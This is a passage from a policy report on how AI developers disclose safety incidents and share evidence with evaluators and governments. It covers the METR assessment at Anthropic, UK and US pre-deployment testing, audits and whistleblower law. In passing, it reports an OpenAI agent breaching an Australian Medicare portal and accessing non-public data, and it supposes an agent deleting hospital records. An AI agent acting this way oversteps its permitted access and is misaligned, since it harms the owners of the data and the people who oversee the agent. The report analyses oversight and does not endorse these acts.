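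Still, the framework produced information that outsiders would probably never have found. Economic theory suggests that a company will stay silent about an incident nobody else saw, yet OpenAI published several cases that happened entirely inside the company. One possible reason is that, after Hugging Face and the wiki, people already suspected there were more cases, so silence had become riskier. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases its teams have reviewed and decided not to publish, so the six cases are weak evidence of how often its models misbehave.

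### Waiting for the investigation to finish

OpenAI delayed telling both the public and Australia mainly because it wanted to finish investigating first. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia*, it said it had planned to send agencies a full account at the end of its review, and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before then. A company that reports too early may get things wrong, or frighten people about a breach that turns out to be minor, for example if it cannot yet rule out that patients' records have leaked.

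But OpenAI had shown in July that it could report an incident before finishing its investigation. In its first notice about Hugging Face, it said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders. It then corrected and extended the notice twice within eight days. It could have sent Services Australia a similar short warning in August. The portal's vulnerability still existed in September, so other attackers could have used it during the 29 days when OpenAI knew and the agency did not.

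Hugging Face had already announced its intrusion when OpenAI came forward in July, whereas nobody in Australia knew about the Medicare breach in August. OpenAI may have been slower to report the Medicare breach because it had less to lose by waiting when no one was asking questions. There is no direct evidence of this motive, and its security team, which was reviewing billions of runs, may have been overwhelmed.

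Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and questioned the late notice, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister at the time, had met Altman earlier in September. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then.

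Information Age reports that Australian government officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. They had practical reasons for this, since the agency was still investigating and securing its systems. But a government embarrassed by a weakness in its own website also has a reason to delay. Once a company has told the authorities about an incident, public disclosure may depend on both of them.

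### How far the companies can be compared

Anthropic has the best record of publishing first in these cases, because it disclosed both its July and its October incidents itself. But its July disclosure came ten days after OpenAI's, when the whole industry was already under scrutiny. OpenAI confirmed three events after someone else had made them public or was about to, and published six smaller cases unprompted. Google commented when a newspaper contacted it. The Philadelphia police waited about two months to hear from Anthropic, not much less than the 84 days that Services Australia waited to hear from OpenAI.

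The number of known incidents is a poor measure of how careful each company is. OpenAI says it reviewed billions of test and training runs, while Anthropic's July disclosure was based on 141,006 runs. A company that searches more of its logs will find more incidents, even if its models behave no worse. OpenAI also received more outside attention, as researchers and reporters looked for further traces of its agents after July.

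Other developers may have had similar incidents that they did not detect or did not disclose. Borak mentions a hacking incident involving a Meta model, which has received much less attention. Such incidents can easily stay hidden. In the Medicare case, Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, and might never have known about it if OpenAI had not searched its old logs and sent an email.

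## Who may test models and who may publish the findings

Incident reports are written after something has gone wrong. Outsiders who test a model before its release, or read a developer's internal records, can find a danger earlier and don't have to rely on the developer's own account. But they need permission to do this, and the public may read only as much of their findings as someone decides to allow. In the autumn of 2026, developers, evaluators and governments argued over both access and publication.

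### Editorial independence in public and in private

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

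The talks were about embedded evaluation, in which an outside organisation's staff work inside a developer's offices. Both companies feared that these evaluators could take secrets to a rival. The ideas discussed included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. But staff may speak less frankly in an interview if a colleague is listening, and an evaluator who has seen only one company has nothing to compare it with.

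Control over reports protects the companies against the risk that an honest report reveals something valuable. The fear of leaks doesn't explain why they wanted that control, since an evaluator who wanted to help a rival would hardly do it in a published document. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, the amount of computing power a company devotes to automated research would interest both a competitor and anyone trying to work out how soon the company's models might become too capable for its safeguards.

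Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to the two sources, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that the Reuters report did not fit all of its work. It said evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but newcomers needed its approval for their reports until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a say over reports as a whole. It said it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose when the cuts are large.

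A right to approve a report is much stronger than a right to remove secrets from it, because a company could withhold approval to block a conclusion it disliked. By its own account, Anthropic kept the right of approval over the evaluators who had the least experience working with it.

Developers also choose who evaluates them, and an evaluator that depends on a developer for income or even access has a reason to judge it leniently. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays for the work. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the independence of the whole field and the state of its science.

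### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has tried to limit this dependence by refusing payment from the companies it assesses, but it still needs them for access to their models. METR states on its home page that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free tokens (credit for using the models).

There is some evidence that METR can criticise a developer and be invited back. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic later gave METR much deeper access. This is only one case, and Anthropic had publicly promised to work with evaluators, so dropping its best-known critic would have looked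 bad.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. This is tiered disclosure, with a private organisation in a role that a regulator might otherwise fill.

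Two news reports described the terms differently, and both turned out to be right. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not silence the evaluators because it had no veto over their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require METR to cut some sensitive findings.

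On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

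The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

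Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators state that they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. METR reports that Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It adds that some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

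The explanation is plausible. A company has reason to hide whatever would speed up its rivals if it wants to win a race, and also if it thinks the whole field is moving too fast. Anthropic says it holds the second view. Ding's economic model of warnings implies that Anthropic would also hide its progress, because evidence of a lead may provoke a rival. But Anthropic let METR publish that it was accelerating. The cuts seem to protect details of how it accelerated, or how METR could tell, more than the fact that it did.

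METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had cut anything and whether METR's findings depended on the cut material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, as they do with Tesla's hidden crash narratives but did not with Cruise's report. They still have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence. METR concedes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A second opinion is most useful when evidence is this uncertain, but nobody outside the two organizations can give one.

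*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raised this problem six weeks before the assessment came out. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because they do not make standardised claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape control. Investors accept an accountant's opinion without seeing the company's books because accountants follow agreed rules, but AI evaluators have no such rules and can offer only a judgement. She thinks nobody can develop safety standards from judgements whose basis is secret.

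Outside findings can be published with less secrecy than this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported that, apart from what the text noted, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The difference is probably due partly to the subject. A finding that agents might slip out of control would embarrass a developer, but the speed of its research, and the reasons for that speed, are central to its business.

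### A private report that differed from the public one

METR also showed how much an outsider can add without publishing the evidence. Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version that Anthropic gave METR, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

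The public sentence was true if the estimate was right, but a reader who took it literally could have imagined any number between one and two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without METR, the public would have had only the vaguer statement and no way of knowing that a more precise one existed.

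On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She wrote that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

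Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the worry that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request helps to separate Anthropic's possible motives. If Anthropic is worried only that rivals will read the evidence, it should be willing to provide a confidential copy, as long as the committee can keep it secret. If it refuses again, it may doubt that politicians and their staff can keep the evidence secret, or it may not want to set a precedent for other parliaments. A refusal would not show that the evidence is worse than METR's summary suggests, because METR has seen it and was free to state its conclusions.

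OpenAI has given evaluators less access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he points out that the agreements fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, which was to give evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

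### Voluntary testing by governments

Government testers have an advantage over METR because their income doesn't come from the industry and they can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. But in Britain and the United States, they too depend on developers' consent. The American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. CAISI made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements don't legally require a company to submit any particular model. The British AISI has also relied on companies to give access voluntarily since 2023.

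For a time the two institutes worked closely together. In late 2024 they jointly tested a model from Anthropic and another from OpenAI before release, and published their findings.

By the summer of 2026, the American arrangements had become less voluntary. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, during a review of cybersecurity risks. Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. In July two people told CNBC that the White House was deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration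 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announcement, unless the official meant that the approvals had no legal force.

### Britain loses its early access

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 September | News reports say that Anthropic did not submit its latest model to AISI |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
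| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had tested them |
| 25 September | A British official confirms the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has withdrawn the request |
| 3 December | A British minister tells Parliament that AISI "continues to test" leading models before deployment |

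The American government seems to have been at least partly responsible for Anthropic not giving its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), although the first reports suggested that the company had made the choice itself. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit its model, and described British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI in future. Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked for the US review to come first, and that Anthropic appeared to have complied.

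Nobody has published the date of the request, so Anthropic may have decided before it received one. A senior American official told Politico that testing at home first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not always excluded Britain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that AISI had typically tested models before their release.

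The official's first reason was that the developers are American companies. The second, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure that American systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners. The second reason deserves some weight, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software will find them in government networks too, and officials would want to repair those before more people could use it, even in an allied country. But AISI's staff are professional testers, and there are far fewer of them than there were American organisations already using Mythos 5.1, so keeping the model from them can only have reduced the danger slightly.

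Asking Britain to wait until the American review ends could prevent its testers from examining a model before release. Suppose the American review takes three weeks and the developer releases the model on the day it ends. If the British testers then find that a safeguard fails, customers will already be relying on it.

Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic did say in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model.

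The evidence that access has returned is weaker than the evidence that it was lost. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) is a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's story. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded when Reuters asked about it. The British government's latest statement is consistent with the story. In a written answer to the Conservative MP David Reed, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that AISI had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing "the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA: Anthropic*, 2026).

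Reed had asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to his American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next model and about proposals to let the US government halt dangerous development. Elmore replied that the two countries talk regularly about AI and that foreign ministers had discussed its risks at a G7 meeting in November. He didn't quite answer the question, and he didn't list the models or mention the interruption in September. eSafety would have sent a follow-up letter to a company that replied this way. But diplomats have a reason to be vague that companies lack, since the American government might speak less freely in private if Britain reported each conversation.

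### What the United States keeps to itself

The American government has also kept the public from learning how its testing works. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework, and the two sides reached an agreement in September 2026. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The same office had asked developers to withhold their models from British testers.

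Officials could easily defend keeping secret the list of attacks they try against a model, because hostile states could learn from it what the United States fears and which methods to attempt. It is harder to justify hiding from the public which models the framework covers, how long a review takes or what happens after a bad result. Developers may welcome even that secrecy. Like the small vendors who worried about cities' public records, they might hand over less if a rival could request the file.

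The refusal also makes the developers hard to judge. If a company says it gave the government everything officials asked for, outsiders can't tell whether that was a full set of test results or a demonstration and a summary.

### What one institute should tell another

AISI and its American counterpart belong to an international network of similar institutes, most of them in countries without a frontier developer. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way for the two to decide what to pass on. Under this proposal, they should share useful information with the network if it is neither proprietary nor sensitive and a leak would neither help someone build more capable models nor threaten national security. If it clearly fails either test, they should keep it from the network, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. Doubtful cases depend on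 each country's priorities.

| Thurnherr's tier | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers", to share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for tests and for managing risk; testing software; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area", to decide case by case | Early research results; forecasts of risks and capabilities; detailed test methods; test results shared after a model's release |
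| "High Trust", to keep from the network | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; model weights and other company secrets; reports of cyber incidents at developers |

Her reasons for caution are partly commercial. Institutes that cannot compel disclosure depend on companies' trust. If AISI passed a developer's secrets to a dozen governments, the developer might tell AISI less next time, and AISI might not know what to ask for. Her other reasons concern security. Detailed methods for getting dangerous answers from a model help criminals as well as testers, and even a leaked test result can lead a competitor to research it would not have thought promising.

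She also sees good reasons to share. Institutes that agree on standards spare companies from conflicting demands, and make it less attractive for developers to move to the country with the weakest rules. Smaller institutes can avoid repeating work. (Thurnherr adds that some repetition is healthy, because a mistake in a new field may go unnoticed if everyone relies on a single result.)

The lowest tier includes comparing definitions of reportable incidents, which governments badly need to do. California and the EU, for example, define these incidents differently, and they could compare definitions without revealing any company's secrets.

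A finding that a model helps novices with a pathogen moves from the top tier to the middle one once the model is released. This protects the developer's launch, but a foreign government learns of the danger only when its citizens can already use the model. Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories are broad and that the balance would shift if the institutes gained powers to compel disclosure.

In her paper, she assumes that Britain and the United States both have privileged access to developers, and asks what they owe everyone else. The events of September 2026 undermine this assumption. Britain has a large and respected institute, but most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies, and for a few weeks its position was closer to that of the smaller members of the network.

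### What Chinese developers file

Chinese developers have to give their government much more information than they publish. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Inspectors can also require the company to explain the source, scale and types of its training data, how people labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

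The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. The lists name each service and the company behind it but do not include the assessments, so readers abroad can learn almost nothing about how a chatbot passed.

The filings may contain less about catastrophic risk than their length suggests. A technical standard issued in 2024 listed 31 risks for companies to assess, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. It called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable responses to at least 90% of a sample of them. A model could pass such a test and still be able to break into a hospital's network. The Interim Measures also exempt technology that a company does not offer to the public in China, which leaves out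 models that developers use only internally.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 goes further than the White House's request by forbidding organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether a regulator such as the EU's AI Office would count as a law enforcement body when it asks a Chinese developer for test records. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer to seek permission first, or to send only what is already public.

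### How one government affects what another learns

Mythos 5.1 is the best evidence that a government can change what a company shows to a foreign government. The American request may not have been the only cause, but because of it, outsiders can't use the missing model to judge Anthropic's own willingness to cooperate with Britain.

The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. It received the same request, but no one has confirmed that it withheld a particular model from AISI as a result. It is also unknown whether either company gave the British testers written results instead of the models, though the testers might have learned a good deal from them.

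Beyond this there is mostly conjecture, and no public document shows that any of the following has happened. Companies that need the US government's goodwill, for export permissions or contracts, may hold back from foreign officials without being asked. They may also find a request convenient, because it lets them avoid an unwelcome test and blame Washington. Secrecy about the American framework could add to the problem, since British testers who do not know what CAISI has already examined may repeat its work or assume that it covered something it did not.

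A government's legal power to demand access probably matters too. AISI had no power to insist on seeing Mythos 5.1, whereas the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses it access. If the US government asked an American developer to keep a model from the Commission, the developer would have to either offend its own government or risk that fine. It could avoid the choice by not offering the model in Europe, as Chub AI did when it left Australia, and the Commission would then have much less authority to ask about the model.

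## Proposals for getting fuller answers

Most proposals for fuller disclosure address one of three reasons a developer might not share safety information: it fears its rivals, it fears a lawsuit, or it never ran the relevant test. Each reason needs a different remedy. The evidence for these proposals comes mainly from other industries, because few regulators or AI companies have tried them for long.

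### Giving the details to fewer readers

Tiered disclosure suits a company that would tell a regulator things it would not tell a competitor. Kolt and colleagues would share training details only with governments. They also suggest ways to persuade developers to take part. A developer would receive other companies' findings on risks and safeguards only if it contributed its own. The copies of its reports sent to rivals and outside experts could omit its name, though readers might guess it from the tests described. Companies could also pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith, which should reassure companies that fear being the only one to disclose.

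Under a rule that only contributors receive information, a developer that contributes nothing would not learn of a flaw that everyone else had fixed, and its users would stay exposed. Such a developer may also have the weakest safeguards.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, apply tiered disclosure to models that companies use on their own work. California already requires summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use but doesn't specify which facts they must contain. The paper lists questions for developers to answer, some of them precise, such as what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether models usually work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Developers would publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators,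 every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever came sooner.

For companies that find the full list too costly, the paper picks out four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- what safeguards apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

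Only the last asks for a number, so a company could still answer the other three in generalities.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because the reports leave a written record. This seems optimistic, because Cruise also left a written record, and it mattered only because officials learned about the dragging from someone else.

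Events in 2026 give tiered disclosure some support. Anthropic gave METR a more precise estimate of its research speed-up than it gave the public. But X Corp left gaps even in the answers it gave eSafety in confidence. Confidentiality helps when a company fears competitors or bad publicity, but helps much less when the company fears the regulator or hasn't made the effort to answer.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 22 experts at a 2026 workshop on estimating AI risks also favoured tiers, with broad conclusions shared widely and detailed attack scenarios kept for trusted technical bodies. Some thought that the steps in a risk estimate, from a model's ability to actual harm, are often more useful to outsiders than the numbers, and less sensitive. A company could therefore publish much of its reasoning without the figures, though Cotra's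 objection to secret evidence would still apply to whatever it withheld.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests that companies tell governments before a training run starts how much computing power they will use, what the model should be able to do, and how many weeks testers will have. Officials could check whether the computing power, the amount of data and the length of the run fit the predicted abilities, and ask questions if they don't. After the release, they could check whether testers got the promised weeks. A company that commits to these details before it knows the results has less room to choose the flattering ones afterwards. Companies would mainly object that rivals could learn their release dates and costs, which is why Belfield would let governments see some details that the public does not.

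### Legal protection for those who report

Some companies stay silent because a frank report could become evidence against them in court. Kolt and colleagues want a safe harbour, like those in environmental and financial regulation, that protects developers from liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. The workshop's participants had a similar worry about anyone who discloses a danger before a fix exists. They also wanted a neutral body to receive reports, and cited the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to give safety data directly to their regulator.

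The effects of a safe harbour depend on which liabilities it limits. Suppose a developer reports within a day that its agent has deleted a hospital's appointment records. A narrow safe harbour would reduce the regulator's fine because the report was prompt, but the hospital could still sue for its losses. A broad one would also block the hospital's claim. That would be unfair to the hospital, and it could reduce disclosure, since a developer that must pay for harm has a reason to warn customers so that they can protect themselves.

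In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are wary of shielding developers broadly from liability. They warn that almost everyone would be worse off if companies received a shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. They think the case for a shield is strongest when users deliberately misuse a model in a way the developer could not plausibly have prevented.

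The safe harbour they do recommend protects outside auditors and researchers. A small auditor that publishes a damaging finding might face a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell, so it may prefer to avoid the riskiest systems. The protection would have these terms:

- It covers good-faith testing under published rules.
- The tester must disclose flaws responsibly, must not take or misuse sensitive information, and must not break other laws.
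- It covers account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a developer can stop a researcher's work by cutting off access.
- It is not blanket immunity. In a dispute, testers must show that they met the conditions.

It must also not create a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. Developers could offer much of this by contract without waiting for a new law, as many software companies already do for people who find security flaws.

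It is unclear whether a safe harbour would make AI developers more forthcoming. Under the EU's code of practice, filing an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki but not about RubyGems, so this assurance alone did not produce consistent reporting.

### Audits that check the answers

Unlike a confidential questionnaire, an audit can catch a false or selective answer. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by outside auditors who have secure access to non-public information. The auditors would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

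The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of different depth. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more internal material, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the whole organisation. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible; at the fourth, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

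Outsiders can also find things the company does not know. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Even honest answers to a questionnaire could not have revealed them.

Auditors still struggle to confirm that they have seen everything. Someone could switch off a safety feature after the auditors leave, or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying insiders who reveal omissions and accounting for all of a developer's computing power, so that an undeclared model would leave an unexplained gap.

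The published summary of an audit would state its scope, level of assurance and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that the summary was fair. The board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. If the company and the auditor disagreed about whether to remove something, an arbitrator or a standards body would decide. METR had no such recourse when Anthropic removed evidence from its assessment.

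Cotra thinks it is too early to speak of auditing AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no universally accepted, detailed criteria. Auditors will tick boxes and miss real dangers if the criteria are too rigid, and companies will shop around for a lenient auditor if they are too loose. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a body to supervise the auditors, like the one the United States created for the auditors of public companies after the Enron scandal. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they are recommending a larger role for their own profession.

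### Employees who know what is missing

Employees may already know about omissions that an auditor would have to discover. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024) describes an open letter that current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. The staff wrote that, because of broad confidentiality agreements, they could raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Existing whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly covered illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

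The staff asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Until they had one, they wanted to be free to go public. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, and that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors.

California's SB 53 meets some of these demands. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employers cannot lawfully retaliate against any employee who reports a suspected breach of the Act to the authorities. This protects an engineer who reports that a published safety claim is materially false, or that the company never reported a critical safety incident. Employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of such incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees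 an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform the board each quarter.

The Act has large gaps, though. It does not cover contractors, whom developers often hire to test models. A danger that might kill 40 people falls below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, although a lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 in about ten and a half minutes.

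Employees who face retaliation can lose far more than a salary. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put engineers' median pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares or similar rewards. Foreign staff who are dismissed may also lose the right to stay in the United States. Ganz and Koch want laws that explicitly compensate for lost shares, let whistleblowers stay in the country temporarily, and set fines as a percentage of revenue. They would also protect safety researchers who report dangers as a routine part of their work, because an employer could otherwise argue that they were only doing their jobs. They would not ask American legislators to protect disclosures to the public, which the 2024 letter called for, because such protection has no precedent in the United States.

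Ganz and Koch argue that whistleblowing works, citing figures from other industries, where whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits expose 16.5%. The comparison may not hold for AI, because fraud is a recognised crime, whereas two competent researchers can disagree about whether a test result is dangerous.

Reports also need a recipient who understands them. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey of employees at frontier developers by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the advocacy group that Koch founded. No respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. In Europe, the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

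Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. AIWI wants the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws as well as federal ones, because the states have legislated faster than Congress.

### Warnings between developers

The disclosure laws don't require developers to warn their rivals, but members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but gives no examples.

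The restriction on use should make companies more willing to share a trick that gets past everyone's filters. It is less reassuring for a company that has found a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model, because competitors would learn from the disclosure alone how far ahead the company is. Ding's confidential channel avoids this problem by excluding rivals, whereas the Forum shares the information with them.

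The brief, published in May 2026, also sets out the industry's objections to compulsory incident reports. The Forum fears that broad definitions would give officials too many trivial reports and that vague ones would lead companies to report different things. It wants near misses and early warnings to go through voluntary channels instead. The incidents later that year showed that the Forum was right about vagueness. But most of those incidents did not clearly meet the existing legal thresholds, so under the Forum's approach governments would have learned of them only if a company chose to disclose them.

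The Forum also argues that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if officials expect a full analysis. Regulators can avoid this by asking for a short first notice and a fuller report later, as the American road safety regulator does with car crashes.

Its last objection, that companies will tell each other less about problems if doing so triggers a duty to report them to the state, is harder to answer. Lawmakers could specify that sharing information does not itself create a duty to report, but that any incident meeting the legal definition must be reported whether or not the company has shared it.

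### Forms that people can finish

A badly designed form produces poor answers even from willing companies. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing systems that people use to tell developers about flaws in AI systems, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Someone who found a flaw affecting several companies' models often had to fill in several forms that asked for much the same information in different ways.

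The people who report flaws wanted short forms and warned that long ones would put them off, while the developers and agencies that receive the reports wanted detail. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through its website, a programming interface or other companies' products. A report that identifies the system only as "Claude" doesn't help an engineer much.

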